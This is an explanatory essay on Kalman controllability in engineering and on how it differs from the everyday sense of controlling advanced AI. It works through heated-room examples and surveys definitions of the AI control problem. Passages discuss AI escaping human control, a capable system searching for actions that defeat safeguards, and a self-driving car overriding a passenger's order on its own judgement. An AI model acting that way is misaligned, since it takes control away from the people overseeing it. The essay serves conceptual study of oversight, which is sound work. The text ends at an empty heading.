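# Kalman Controllability and the Everyday Sense of Controlling AI

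## Background: systems, inputs and the fallacy of equivocation

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as desired by choosing its inputs. In Rudolf Kalman's sense, a system is *controllable* if, for any two states, some input can drive it from the first to the second in finite time. People who fear losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the related word "control" for a different concern. Their "AI control problem" is the problem of keeping highly capable AI from acting against human wishes or interests while still benefiting from it.

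Some arguments that nobody can control advanced AI rely on results about Kalman controllability to support a conclusion about control in the everyday sense. Judging whether that step is legitimate takes a little logic and a little control theory, most of which can be explained using the example of a heated room.

### A room with a heater

A small room has one electric radiator, and it is 5 °C outdoors. The radiator can draw between 0 and 2 kilowatts. The electricity warms the radiator, the radiator warms the room, and the room loses heat through its walls. A person at the dial can choose only the power. The power is therefore the *input*, which is what someone outside the system can choose in order to influence it.

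Predicting the room's temperature requires knowing the radiator's current temperature as well as the room's. Suppose the thermometer reads 20 °C and the heater is off. If the heater has been off for hours, the radiator is at about 22 °C and the room is cooling by about two and a half degrees an hour. If someone turned the heater off a moment ago, the radiator may still be at 38 °C, and the room is getting warmer. Given both temperatures, knowing the past doesn't improve the prediction. The two temperatures make up the *state*, the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how a system will develop. *Feedback Systems*, a control theory textbook by Åström and Murray (2008), quotes a 1969 description by Kalman and two colleagues of the state as a kind of "memory or accumulation of past causes".

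The *dynamics* of a system are the rule by which its state changes. Let x₁ be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the outdoors, x₂ the same for the radiator, and u the power in kilowatts. A prime marks the rate of change per hour. With plausible numbers the rule is

x₁′ = −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂

x₂′ = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 20u

The first line describes the room, which cools faster the warmer it is and gains heat from a warm radiator. The second describes the radiator, which gives up heat in proportion to the gap between it and the room, and which each kilowatt warms by 20 degrees an hour. Engineers pack both lines into one. Write x for the pair (x₁, x₂), A for the square table of the four numbers that multiply x₁ and x₂, and B for the column (0, 20) that multiplies u. Then

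x′ = Ax + Bu

In this equation, the rate at which the state changes is the sum of a contribution from the present state and a contribution from the present input. A describes what the system does without input, and B describes where the input enters. The zero in B means that electricity warms the room only through the radiator. An equation of this form suits *linear* systems, in which effects add up, so that twice the power makes twice the contribution. Many systems are nonlinear, and for these Åström and Murray write the rate of change as a more general function of state and input, though the vocabulary stays the same.

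If somebody opens a window, the temperature also changes, but the person at the dial did not choose that change. In control theory, a *disturbance* is an influence on the system that the controller does not choose. The controller is the person or device that sets the input. The disturbance appears in the equation as another term on the right-hand side. Whether an influence counts as an input or a disturbance depends on whose control is at issue. The window is an input for the person who opens and closes it, but a disturbance for a thermostat in the same room.

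Disturbances are the main reason for *feedback*. In these equations, a constant power of 1.5 kilowatts eventually holds the room at 20 °C, as long as it stays at 5 °C outdoors. A timer could supply that. But if the outdoor temperature falls to 1 °C, the room drifts down to 16 °C, because the timer doesn't respond to temperature. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the dial setting, and turns the heat up or down according to the difference. With a thermostat, the average power rises to 1.9 kilowatts and the room stays near 20 °C. The thermostat needs no forecast, and it works equally well whether the cause was the weather or the window. Åström and Murray define feedback generally, as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. Here the heater changes the room's temperature, which in turn changes the heater's output.

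Feedback has limits. When it is below freezing outdoors, no thermostat can make this heater hold the room at 20 °C, because that would take more than its 2 kilowatts. Feedback can also cause oscillation and even runaway behaviour, as Åström and Murray warn. This can start, as in their thermostat example, when the thermostat waits until the room reaches the right temperature before cutting the power. The hot radiator then heats the room above that temperature, so a good thermostat switches off a little early.

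The last notion is the *reachable set*, all the states or outputs that some input can produce from a given starting point, often within a time limit. (An output is a measured quantity, such as the thermometer reading.) If the room and the radiator both start at 5 °C, the same as outdoors, full power brings the room to about 7 °C in one hour, and less power can bring it to any temperature in between. The reachable room temperatures for one hour therefore run from 5 to about 7 °C. For five hours, they run from 5 to about 16 °C. With unlimited time, the room can come as close as one likes to 25 °C. It can never fall below 5 °C, because a heater does not cool.

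The reachable set of full states has a less obvious shape than this, because each state is a pair of temperatures. From that cold start, no setting of the dial can produce a room at 20 °C with a radiator at 10 °C, because a radiator that heats a room is not colder than the room. The system can reach some other pairs but not stay at them. A room at 20 °C with a radiator at 38 °C is one example, because a radiator that hot keeps warming the room past 20 °C. Kalman's condition requires the reachable set from every starting state to include every state.

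### One word, two meanings

*Equivocation* is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the argument seems valid when it is not. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example: the end of life is death; happiness is the end of life; therefore death is happiness. Each premise sounds acceptable and the conclusion seems to follow, but few people would accept that death is happiness.

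A mechanical way to find the fault is to give the suspect word the same meaning in every line, check whether the argument is valid and its premises true, and repeat with the other meaning. If "end" means the point at which life stops, the argument is valid, but its second premise is false, since happiness is not the moment of dying. If "end" means purpose, the argument is still valid, but its first premise is false, since death is not what life is for. Both premises are true only if "end" means one thing in the first and another in the second, and then the conclusion does not follow. *Clarifying Arguments*, part of an open logic textbook from the University of Minnesota, likewise explains that no choice of meanings makes the premises reasonable while keeping the argument valid.

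The death example is easy to see through, so the textbook's other case is better practice. A university announced that its libraries had gone from 4 million volumes to 5 million in four years, an increase of 25 per cent, which made its collection the third largest among the country's university libraries. The arithmetic is right, but someone in the stacks overheard one library worker tell another that the count now included free government publications for the first time. Suppose that was true. If "volume" excludes those publications, the new total is too high; if it includes them, the old total is too low (assuming the library already had some). Neither reading makes both figures correct. The library may still have grown by a quarter, but the announcement gives no reason to believe it. In general, exposing an equivocation refutes the argument but leaves open whether its conclusion is true.

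An ambiguous word makes an argument fallacious only when the argument depends on a change in the word's meaning. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, imagines a biology teacher who reasons that bats are mammals, that bats fly, and that some mammals therefore fly. This reasoning is fine, even though "bat" also names a piece of sports equipment. It would go wrong if the second premise were that bats have handles. The same goes for technical terms that depart from ordinary speech. A physicist is right to say that a porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, even if the porter rightly calls it hard work. The error would be to conclude that porters who stand still have not earned their pay because they do no work. That argument switches from the physicist's sense of "work" to the ordinary one.

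Stoneham also disputes the usual account of what is wrong with equivocation. On the encyclopedia's account, it is a defect of logic because the meaning shifts between one line and the next and the conclusion does not follow. Stoneham holds that someone who equivocates does intend a single meaning, so the argument as intended is valid, but the arguer lacks a reason to believe all the premises in that meaning. The two-reading test catches the fault on either account. If Stoneham is right, though, a critic of a subtle argument has to look beyond its words to the reasons its author gives for each premise, and see which meaning those reasons support. The author can answer the charge by giving reasons for every premise in the same meaning.

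A double meaning misleads more easily when the two meanings are close. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998), a conference paper on argumentation, contrasts "bank", which hardly anyone would confuse in an argument about rivers and money, with "obligatory", as used in this argument: acts that the law prescribes are obligatory; failing to do what is obligatory deserves disapproval; so failing to do what the law prescribes deserves disapproval. The first premise is plainly true of legal obligation and the second of moral obligation, but a reader may well miss the switch because the two notions are similar and often apply to the same acts. The similarity also makes it easier to defend the argument. The arguer might defend the claim that whatever the law prescribes is also morally obligatory, or say that they meant obligation in a broad sense that covers both kinds and defend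 the premises in that sense. The paper therefore advises checking whether a reasonable defence of this sort exists before alleging the fallacy.

"Control", like "obligatory", has closely related senses. Its technical and everyday senses both concern getting a system to do one thing and not another, and even specialists disagree about what it means. Åström and Murray note that the term has many meanings, which vary between communities, and for their own purposes define it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that engineering definitions do not cover a schoolteacher or a political party, either of which can be very much in control. They also complain that writers on AI, including those who discuss loss of control at length, tend not to establish first what control is.

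Because the everyday sense of control is so loosely defined, it is easy to slip into using the technical one instead. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a message to fellow control engineers in which Chong traces the AI control problem to "the lack of controllability of machines". Chong may have meant the word in the everyday sense or in Kalman's, and the ambiguity is harmless in a passing remark, but it matters in a proof. Anyone who starts from a theorem about Kalman's property and ends with a warning about AI can keep Kalman's meaning throughout, but then the conclusion is about which states some input can reach. Otherwise, they must add and justify a premise that connects Kalman's property to the thing people fear losing.

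## Kalman controllability: what it says and how it is tested

Kalman worked out the definition of controllability in early 1959 and presented it in June 1960 at a congress on automatic control in Moscow. Most control engineers then described a system by its *transfer function*, a formula that links the output directly to the input. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, call the mathematics behind this approach elegant and powerful, but it covered only linear systems with constant coefficients, and mostly those with one input and one output. Kalman added the system's state to the description. The input acts on the state, and the state determines the output. Engineers could then ask whether the input could influence the whole state. A transfer function often doesn't show this, because any part of the state that the input cannot influence cancels out of the formula,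 like a common factor in a fraction.

The question grew out of a practical problem. In 1954 Kalman pointed out that a controller acting at regular intervals can bring the error in a linear system to exactly zero in a finite time, which engineers call a *dead-beat* response. Other controllers only make the error shrink. The method worked in the usual cases, but nobody had a rigorous proof. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman admits to a "serious conceptual error" in a 1957 paper. The error was trying to show that the necessary condition almost always holds instead of making it an assumption of the theorem. By the time of the Moscow congress the condition had a name, and *On the General Theory of Control Systems* cites the dictum that "a good theorem eventually becomes a definition".

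Controllability mattered to engineers because it determines whether they can build certain kinds of controller. Kalman proved in Moscow that a linear system allows a dead-beat controller exactly when it is controllable. The same condition applies to optimal regulation, which means returning a system to its desired state with the smallest total error. A solution exists however heavily the designer weights later errors exactly when the system is controllable. The 1968 lectures add that a designer who can measure the whole state can use feedback to give a linear system any rates of decay and oscillation if and only if the system is controllable. Bernhard and Deschamps report that the Apollo lunar programme took up Kalman's theories almost at once.

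Soviet mathematicians around Lev Pontryagin had independently found the same algebraic condition. According to Kalman, they used it as a technical requirement in problems of reaching a target in the shortest time and did not treat it as a property of the system itself.

### For every start and every target

A system is controllable if, for every starting state x₀ and every target state x₁, some input over a finite time T takes the system from x₀ to x₁. Gilbert (1963) attributes this form of the definition to Kalman. The Moscow paper has a narrower version in which the only target is zero, the state where the system rests when it receives no input. Sontag (1998), in *Mathematical Control Theory*, proves that the two versions are equivalent for linear systems in continuous time.

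When time moves in steps, the choice of definition can matter. A counter that resets to zero at every step, whatever the input, meets the Moscow definition because every state leads to zero. But no input can move it from zero to any other state, so it is not controllable in this report's sense. The 1968 lectures therefore separate controllability (getting to zero) from reachability (getting somewhere from zero) and call them "entirely different concepts".

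The order of "every" and "some" matters too. The input is chosen after the start and the target, so it may differ for each pair. Suppose two identical carts stand one metre apart on parallel, frictionless rails. If both receive the same pushes, they stay one metre apart, so no single sequence of pushes can bring both to the same mark. Each cart is still controllable on its own, because some sequence of pushes will move it from any given start to any given target, but choosing that sequence requires knowing where the cart started.

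### The rank test

For a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu, Kalman's test replaces the impossible task of checking every pair of states with a short calculation. The columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, form a single matrix, where n is the number of quantities in the state. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has *rank* n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions.

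To see why, start the system at zero and give it one brief push. The state moves in the direction B. Then the dynamics take over, and a state that lies along B changes at the rate AB, while that change itself changes at the rate A²B. If h(r) stands for what a brief unit push has turned into after a time r, then

h(r) = B + rAB + (r²/2)A²B + (r³/6)A³B + …

Any input is a succession of brief pushes, and in a linear system their effects add up. Every state the system can reach from zero is therefore a combination of the columns of B, AB, A²B and the later terms. The terms after Aⁿ⁻¹B add no new directions because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a combination of lower powers of A. If the columns cover fewer than n independent directions, some weighted sum of the state's quantities that starts at zero stays there whatever the input, and the system is not controllable.

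It remains to show that a system that passes the test can reach every state. Suppose it could not. Then some weighted sum of the state, with weights ρ that are not all zero, would end at zero under every input. One such input has the value ρ·h(r), the weighted sum of the entries of h(r), at time r before the end. Under this input the weighted sum of the state ends at the integral of (ρ·h(r))². That integral is zero only if ρ·h(r) is zero for every r. By the formula for h(r), the weights ρ then also give zero when applied to B, to AB and to every later column, so the columns do not span the state space and the system fails the test, which is a contradiction. This proof, from Sontag, covers targets reached from zero. From any other start, the system reaches the target under an input that would take it from zero to the difference between the target and the state it would drift to without input.

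The cart gives the simplest example. Let x₁ be its position, x₂ its velocity and u the push for each kilogram of cart, so that

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = u

Here A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B is (0, 1), so AB = (1, 0). The columns (0, 1) and (1, 0) are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart passes the rank test. B represents the effect of a push on velocity, and AB represents the effect of that velocity on position. Pushing the cart forwards and then braking can move it one metre and leave it at rest.

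Only linear systems have a test this simple. The definition makes sense for anything with a state and an input, but in the discussion at Moscow a Soviet participant, Rozonoer, objected that the new concepts were precise only for a specific type of system and became unclear when applied more generally. Kalman conceded that the paper mattered only for linear systems. Almost forty years later, Sontag still describes controllability as far harder to characterise for nonlinear systems.

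### Two rooms and one heater

Two rooms share a single unit that blows warm or cool air equally into both, and no heat passes between them. Let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures of the rooms in degrees above the outdoors, and let u be the rate, in degrees per hour, at which the unit warms them. A negative u means cooling. If both rooms lose heat at the same rate, then with convenient numbers

x₁′ = −x₁ + u

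x₂′ = −x₂ + u

Now B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1), which lies along the same line. The rank is 1, so the system fails. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what has gone wrong:

(x₁ − x₂)′ = −(x₁ − x₂)

The input has disappeared, so the difference between the rooms halves about every 42 minutes no matter how anyone sets the dial. Sending more air to one room only changes which quantity cannot be steered. If room 1 gets twice as much air as room 2, that quantity is x₁ − 2x₂.

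Kalman used an equivalent system in Moscow, and Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives an electrical version: a circuit with a coil and a capacitor whose values match, so that a voltage steers the sum of two state variables and leaves their difference alone. The 1963 paper turns this observation into a definition. A linear system is controllable if no choice of coordinates separates out a part of the state that neither the input nor the rest of the state affects. In the rooms, the coordinates that expose such a part are the average temperature and the difference. (The difference at least dies away by itself, so feedback can keep the rooms from running off to extreme temperatures, which makes the system *stabilizable*.)

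If room 2 has thinner walls and loses heat twice as fast, its equation becomes x₂′ = −2x₂ + u. Then AB is (−1, −2), which does not lie along the same line as (1, 1), so the system passes the test. The unit still heats or cools both rooms equally, but room 2 loses the warmth sooner, so a suitable sequence of heating and cooling can create any temperature difference between them.

When the cooling rates are equal, the unit can still bring the average temperature to any value, because the average responds to the input just as a single room would. This is enough for an owner who cares only about the average. *Output controllability* means that the input can bring a measured output, rather than the whole state, to any target. If the output is y = Cx, where C is a table of the weights that turn the state into measurements, the test is whether CB, CAB and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹B have as many independent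 directions as there are measurements. With equal rates, the average temperature passes this test but the temperature difference does not.

A system can also be state controllable without being output controllable. If the output consists of readings from two perfect thermometers in room 1, no input can make one read 20 and the other 25, even if the rooms have different cooling rates and the whole state is controllable. So a claim of controllability has to specify what someone can steer. People who apply the idea to language models usually mean the output text.

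### Failing is rare, and passing can be worthless

With equal cooling rates, the failure depends on an exact coincidence. Let the rates be a and b, and let p and q be the shares of air that go to the two rooms. The columns B and AB are independent unless their determinant is zero, and the determinant is

pq(a − b)

The system therefore fails the test only if one room gets no air or the rates are exactly equal. A difference of a millionth between the rates is enough to pass. The same is true of linear systems in general. Sontag shows that the pairs (A, B) that fail are the common zeros of a set of polynomials in their entries, and that such zeros form a set of *measure zero*, as a line does in a plane. If all the entries are drawn at random from continuous ranges, the probability of getting an uncontrollable pair is zero. Any uncontrollable pair can also be made controllable by some arbitrarily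 small change to its entries. Kalman's 1957 attempt to prove that the condition almost always holds was therefore nearly right as mathematics, and according to the 1968 lectures it needs only a small technical repair.

All this applies to entries that could have taken any value. If no duct leads to room 2, q is zero by construction, and errors in estimating the cooling rates won't change that. When the entries are measured, passing the test is weak evidence that the real system is controllable, because failure is rare. An engineer who measures two identical rooms will get slightly different rates, so the model will pass even though the rooms themselves fail. Sontag warns of this and adds that a system close to an uncontrollable one will be hard to control.

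How hard is a matter of *input energy*, which engineers usually define as the integral of u² over time. (It is a measure of effort and need not match the electricity bill.) Suppose that both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, with cooling rates 1 and 2, and that the target is (1, −1): room 1 one degree warmer than outdoors and room 2 one degree cooler. There is no time limit. Count time backwards, and let v(r) be the input r hours before the end. By the end, a fraction e^(−r) of its effect survives in room 1 and a fraction e^(−2r) in room 2. The input must therefore satisfy

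∫ e^(−r) v(r) dr = 1

∫ e^(−2r) v(r) dr = −1

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. Many inputs do this. The cheapest is a mixture of the two survival curves, v(r) = αe^(−r) + βe^(−2r). Anything added to such a mixture without changing either integral would cost energy and leave the final temperatures as they were. Substituting the mixture into the two conditions gives

α/2 + β/3 = 1

α/3 + β/4 = −1

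The solution is α = 42 and β = −60. The energy, the integral of v², equals α times the first target value plus β times the second, which is 42 + 60 = 102.

The four coefficients on the left, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/4, are the entries of the *controllability Gramian*, W. For any linear system with one input, W is the integral of h(r)h(r)ᵀ, the table of products of the entries of h(r), over the time available. The system is controllable exactly when W has an inverse, and the least energy that takes it from rest to a state x is then xᵀW⁻¹x. With equal cooling rates, all four coefficients would be 1/2 and W would have no inverse, because α/2 + β/2 would have to equal both 1 and −1.

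With rates 1 and 1.01 the two equations are not quite contradictory. The coefficients are 0.5, 0.4975, 0.4975 and 0.4950, α comes to about 162,000 and β to about −162,800, and the energy is about 325,000. For any two different rates, the energy needed to reach (1, −1) is

2(a + b)((a + b)² + 4ab) / (a − b)²

which grows without limit as the rates approach each other. Warming both rooms by one degree, by contrast, takes an energy of only 2(a + b). That is 6 for rates 1 and 2, and about 4 for rates 1 and 1.01. The nearly identical rooms are easy to steer together and almost impossible to steer apart, though the rank test gives both pairs of rooms the same pass. Sontag's verdict on a system whose Gramian has a very small determinant is that it may be controllable, but not "in a practical sense".

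Kalman had already asked in Moscow whether controllability could be a numerical quantity instead of a yes or no. Input energy is one such quantity. Another is the distance to the nearest uncontrollable system, and Sontag gives a formula for it. For the rooms, this distance is half the gap between the cooling rates, which is 0.5 in one case and 0.005 in the other.

### What the definition leaves out

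A controllable system can reach any state but may not be able to stay there. The cart can reach the one-metre mark at one metre per second, but its motion then carries it past the mark. In the rooms with rates 1 and 2, staying at (1, −1) would take u = 1 for the first room and u = −2 for the second, but both rooms receive the same u. The unit can hold the rooms steady only at states on the line x₁ = 2x₂.

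The definition also places no limit on the path to the target. With rates 1 and 2, the minimum-energy input that reaches (1, −1) heats both rooms, then cools them hard for the last 21 minutes. Room 2 has lost more of the warmth by then, so it ends below the outdoor temperature while room 1 ends above it. Along this path, room 1 gets about five and a half degrees warmer than outdoors, which its occupants might tolerate. With rates 1 and 1.01, the minimum-energy input heats both rooms to almost 300 degrees above the outdoor temperature before bringing them back. This input still satisfies the definition because it reaches the target exactly.

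No real unit could do this, but the definition puts no limit on the size of the input. The heated room in the background section also passes the rank test, because B = (0, 20) and AB = (4, −40) are independent. Yet the room cannot reach some states, because the heater cannot cool. Limits matter even more for a system that grows on its own. Suppose x′ = x + u, where u must lie between −1 and 1. The system would be controllable without the limit, but with it, a system that starts at x = 2 moves away from zero at a speed of at least 1, whatever u is. Kalman stated the general result in 1960, that a controllable linear system with a limited input can return to zero from every state only if none of its natural motions grows exponentially.

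Faster transfers take more energy for the same reason. In theory, a controllable linear system in continuous time can make any transfer in an arbitrarily short time, but Sontag remarks that this never happens in a physical system. Moving the cart one metre from rest to rest in T seconds takes an energy of at least 12/T³, so halving the time multiplies the minimum energy by eight. Controllability also depends on how often the operator can change the input. A pendulum that makes small swings passes the test, but it fails if the operator can adjust the push only once per full swing. A constant push works against the motion for half the swing and with it for the other half, so the pendulum ends the swing with the same position and velocity it started with.

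The equation x′ = Ax + Bu contains no disturbance, so an input chosen to reach a target may miss it when something unexpected happens, as the timer did in the heated room. Feedback can correct the error, but only if something measures the system. Controllability alone guarantees that a suitable input exists, but not that anyone has the information to find it. Kalman therefore paired it with *observability*, which means that the state can be worked out from measurements of the output over a finite time. The Moscow paper's existence theorem for optimal regulation requires both properties when the controller receives only the output.

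The definition also doesn't specify who chooses the input. The rooms with rates 1 and 2 are controllable whether the owner, a tenant or a burglar sets the dial, and any of them could bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures. If the owner has no access to the dial, the rooms are still controllable in Kalman's sense, even though the owner can't control them.

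## What people mean by controlling an AI

Kalman's definition does not account for an owner losing access to the dial, a loss that resembles what people fear from advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "the control problem" a standard phrase. He uses it to mean the problem of controlling what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would do. He distinguishes two kinds of remedy, which Yampolskiy summarises. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, for instance by confining it or adding an off switch. Motivational control shapes the system's goals so that it would do no harm even without restraints. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how to ensure that systems of any degree of intelligence "remain strictly under human control".

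Bostrom and Russell ask for slightly different things. Suppose engineers gave a superintelligence excellent motives that nobody, including the engineers, could change later. The engineers would have controlled what it does, in the sense that they settled it in advance, but nobody could control it afterwards.

### Nearly forty definitions

Yampolskiy collected nearly forty published definitions of the control problem and closely related problems, such as AI alignment, which means making AI pursue what people intend or value. Most of these definitions concern one of four things.

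Some descriptions of controlling an AI are about preventing harm. One author wants to "build AIs in such a way that they will not do nasty things", and another asks what precautions programmers can take against catastrophic misbehaviour. Others are about getting orders carried out, or more loosely about making AI behave as its user intends. A smaller number are about being able to stop or correct a system. One definition of control is the human ability to retain or regain control of a situation, especially when people can no longer understand the AI or instruct it in the normal way. The rest are about being in charge of the outcome. In *Human Compatible* (2019), for example, Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than they are.

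A few definitions don't mention a controller. An AI that "produces good outcomes when you run it" might do so because somebody controls it, or because it happens to be benevolent. The definitions also differ in scope. In what Yampolskiy's source calls the global version, the task is to stop every advanced AI in the world from escaping human control, since a single escape might threaten everyone. A company could therefore fully control its own models without solving the problem.

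Yampolskiy's own definition combines several of these concerns. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and argues that it cannot. The condition about benefiting matters because, without it, humanity could easily solve the problem by not building such an intelligence.

Politicians also combine these senses. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The first of four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. That covers carrying out orders, noticing faults and stopping. Burnham also wants elected governments to shape AI's future, which is control in the sense of being in charge. Combining these aims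 is reasonable in a political statement, but a government could achieve one without the others.

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means for humans to control machines, retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to do his chores. The broom keeps working while the house floods, and when the apprentice chops it in half, both halves keep working. He got exactly what he ordered, but he could not stop it and so could not prevent the flood. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of communication and feedback in machines and living things), used such tales to warn about automatic machines. The essay criticizes these tales for taking the designer's point of view. A designer may be able to control a machine that its users, or the people it affects, cannot.

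### A car told to stop

Yampolskiy separates four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it uses some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

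Each car relies less than the one before on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. Yampolskiy says the AI is in control in the fourth case, delegated control, so people have no control there even though he lists it as a kind of control over AI. But he also considers the first car's literal obedience undesirable, because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory and some of the people who give them are malicious.

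Which car gives the passenger the most control depends on what the passenger needs. The explicit car is the most obedient, the implicit car is the safest in ordinary traffic, and the aligned car does best if the passenger wants a toilet. But if the passenger has smelled smoke, the aligned car guesses wrong and drives on for ten minutes, because it treats an order to stop immediately as evidence about what the passenger wants. A car that interprets orders well is more useful most of the time, but harder to stop when it misinterprets one. The designers could add an emergency button that the car always obeys without interpretation, though this would bring back explicit control for that one command, along with the risk of stopping on the motorway.

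### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, who complain that writers on AI seldom define control, say people are in control when they can choose "plausibly attainable" goals that would not come about anyway, and can dependably reach them. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. Someone who wins a lottery is not in control of it, because they could not win it reliably. Humanity is not in control of the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

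Most of the literature that Chin and colleagues review takes loss of control to mean losing control over the AI itself. Somani and colleagues (2025), for example, define it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. Chin and colleagues think that people care more about getting what they need, which control over the AI may not provide, just as a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, they add, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts and judges cannot reliably do what they set out to do.

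Engineering definitions of control leave out the schoolteacher and the political party, and Chin and colleagues give further reasons for not adopting one. Controlling a nation's economy is very different from controlling a petrochemical plant, and AI now affects both. They also object that existing definitions describe a process for reaching outcomes without connecting it to why somebody wants them. The phrase "someone controls something" obscures the fact that someone chose the goal, and it implies a one-way relation that may not exist.

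These are good reasons for a broad definition, but not reasons against Kalman's in particular. The engineering definitions that Chin and colleagues quote are about making an output behave in a desired way by manipulating an input. Engineers also use "control" for something a person or device does, and "controllability" for a property of the thing being controlled. Still, the definition Chin and colleagues give differs from Kalman's in three ways. It requires only that people can reach the goals they might sensibly set, whereas Kalman's requires that every state be a possible target. It also requires that the goal be reached reliably, not just that some input would reach it. Finally, it includes setting a goal, which has no counterpart in Kalman's definition.

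The definition Chin and colleagues give is weakest at the word "attainable", which they leave to the context and to whoever sets the goals. A prisoner who has learned to want only what the cell allows can set attainable goals and achieve them. Chin and colleagues can reply that he has still lost some control, because they count losing the ability to set goals in one area of life as a partial loss. But that reply requires a standard for which goals a person ought to be able to set.

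Control can be partly lost only if it comes in degrees, and several philosophers hold that it varies in more than one way. Chin and colleagues report that Sven Nyholm (2022) treats control as multidimensional. It can be direct or indirect, for example, and robust or not. Stephen Kearns lists effectiveness, fineness and extent as dimensions of control. A tightrope walker has all three over his own body, since he moves it reliably and precisely and controls many facts about it. Nyholm also disputes the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery, and some forms of control over AIs might also be wrong. In reply, Vacek (2023) suggests that limited yet considerable control over AIs is desirable.

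### Preventive control in symbols

Preventing harm is the easiest of the four everyday senses to state exactly. *Preventive control* means being able to act so that a system stays out of a specified set of bad states, whatever disturbances occur. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), a paper on regulation, describes control in general by a target, which is a point or region among the possible states, and a direction, either to achieve the target or to avoid it. In preventive control, the target is the region of bad states, and the direction is to avoid it.

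The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a similar distinction in 1969, which Winning describes in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (2019). Rescher called the power to assure a desired result positive control and the power to prevent an undesired one negative control. In his example, a reservoir's outlet pipe has two shut-off valves, one after the other, each operated by a different person. Either person can stop the flow alone, so each has full negative control over it. Water flows only if both valves are open, so they have full positive control only jointly. Rescher distinguished both kinds of control from mere influence, which makes a result more or less likely. Taking vitamin pills, for example, may make a cold less likely but does not give anyone control over catching one.

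To write preventive control formally, let F be the set of bad states and x(t) the state at time t, and suppose that the system starts outside F. A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks the input at each moment from what the controller has observed so far. A thermostat follows a simple policy. Let d stand for the whole course of the disturbances. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", preventive control is

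∃π ∀d ∀t ≥ 0: x(t) ∉ F

and Kalman controllability is

∀x₀ ∀x₁ ∃T ∃u: x(T) = x₁

In the second line, the input can differ for each pair of states and has to succeed only at time T, and there are no disturbances. In the first line, the controller has to choose one way of acting before knowing the disturbances, and that choice has to work at every moment from then on. But the first line requires much less of the state, which can be anything outside F.

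For example, suppose the owner of the heated room from the background section keeps orchids that die below 10 °C, so F contains every state with the room colder than that. At full power the radiator eventually holds the room 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature. If the weather is the only disturbance and it never gets colder than −5 °C outside, an ordinary thermostat set to 14 °C protects the orchids in a room that starts warm. If a long spell at −15 °C is possible, no policy can protect them, because even at full power the room would cool towards 5 °C. Whether the owner has preventive control therefore depends on which disturbances count as possible, and a claim to have it means little until someone lists them.

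The order of the quantifiers matters as much here as it did for Kalman. Suppose a goalkeeper can reach any penalty by diving the right way in time, but has to dive before seeing where the ball is going. For every shot there is a dive that would save it, but no single way of diving saves every shot, so the goalkeeper lacks preventive control over goals. Similarly, people can often name an action that would have averted an accident, but the existence of such an action doesn't show that anyone had preventive control.

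"For every disturbance" is a more natural demand for AI than for the weather, where it may seem excessive because the weather isn't trying to kill the orchids. The people trying to control an AI do not choose its actions directly, so for them those actions are disturbances, and a capable system with aims of its own may look for the ones that defeat their control. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* describes Wiener's comparison with a demon, which is more dangerous if it adapts its moves like a player in a game than if it lashes out at random, even if the adaptation is purely mechanical. A safeguard that fails in one case out of a million protects very well against the random demon but may protect very poorly against the adaptive one.

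Two of the remaining everyday senses need only small changes to the formula. Being able to stop a system means that, from any state it may get into, some policy brings it to a harmless state and keeps it there despite any disturbances. The definition Kalman gave in Moscow also had a single fixed target, the state of rest, but it did not require the policy to withstand disturbances. Getting orders carried out means that every order on some list can be given in a way that reliably brings about what it describes. This is closer to Kalman's pattern, with a list of orders in place of all possible states.

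Being in charge of the outcome is different, because the formula can be true no matter who chooses F or follows π. A benevolent AI that decided what was bad for people and protected them from it would satisfy the formula, but the AI would be the controller. Yampolskiy's car at the gym is a small example of this. The formula is also true of a system that would never have entered F anyway, since the policy can then be to do nothing. This resembles the sunrise that Chin and colleagues exclude. Only someone who wants to be in charge, and not just to avoid harm, has a reason to mind.

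### How close ordinary usage comes to Kalman's

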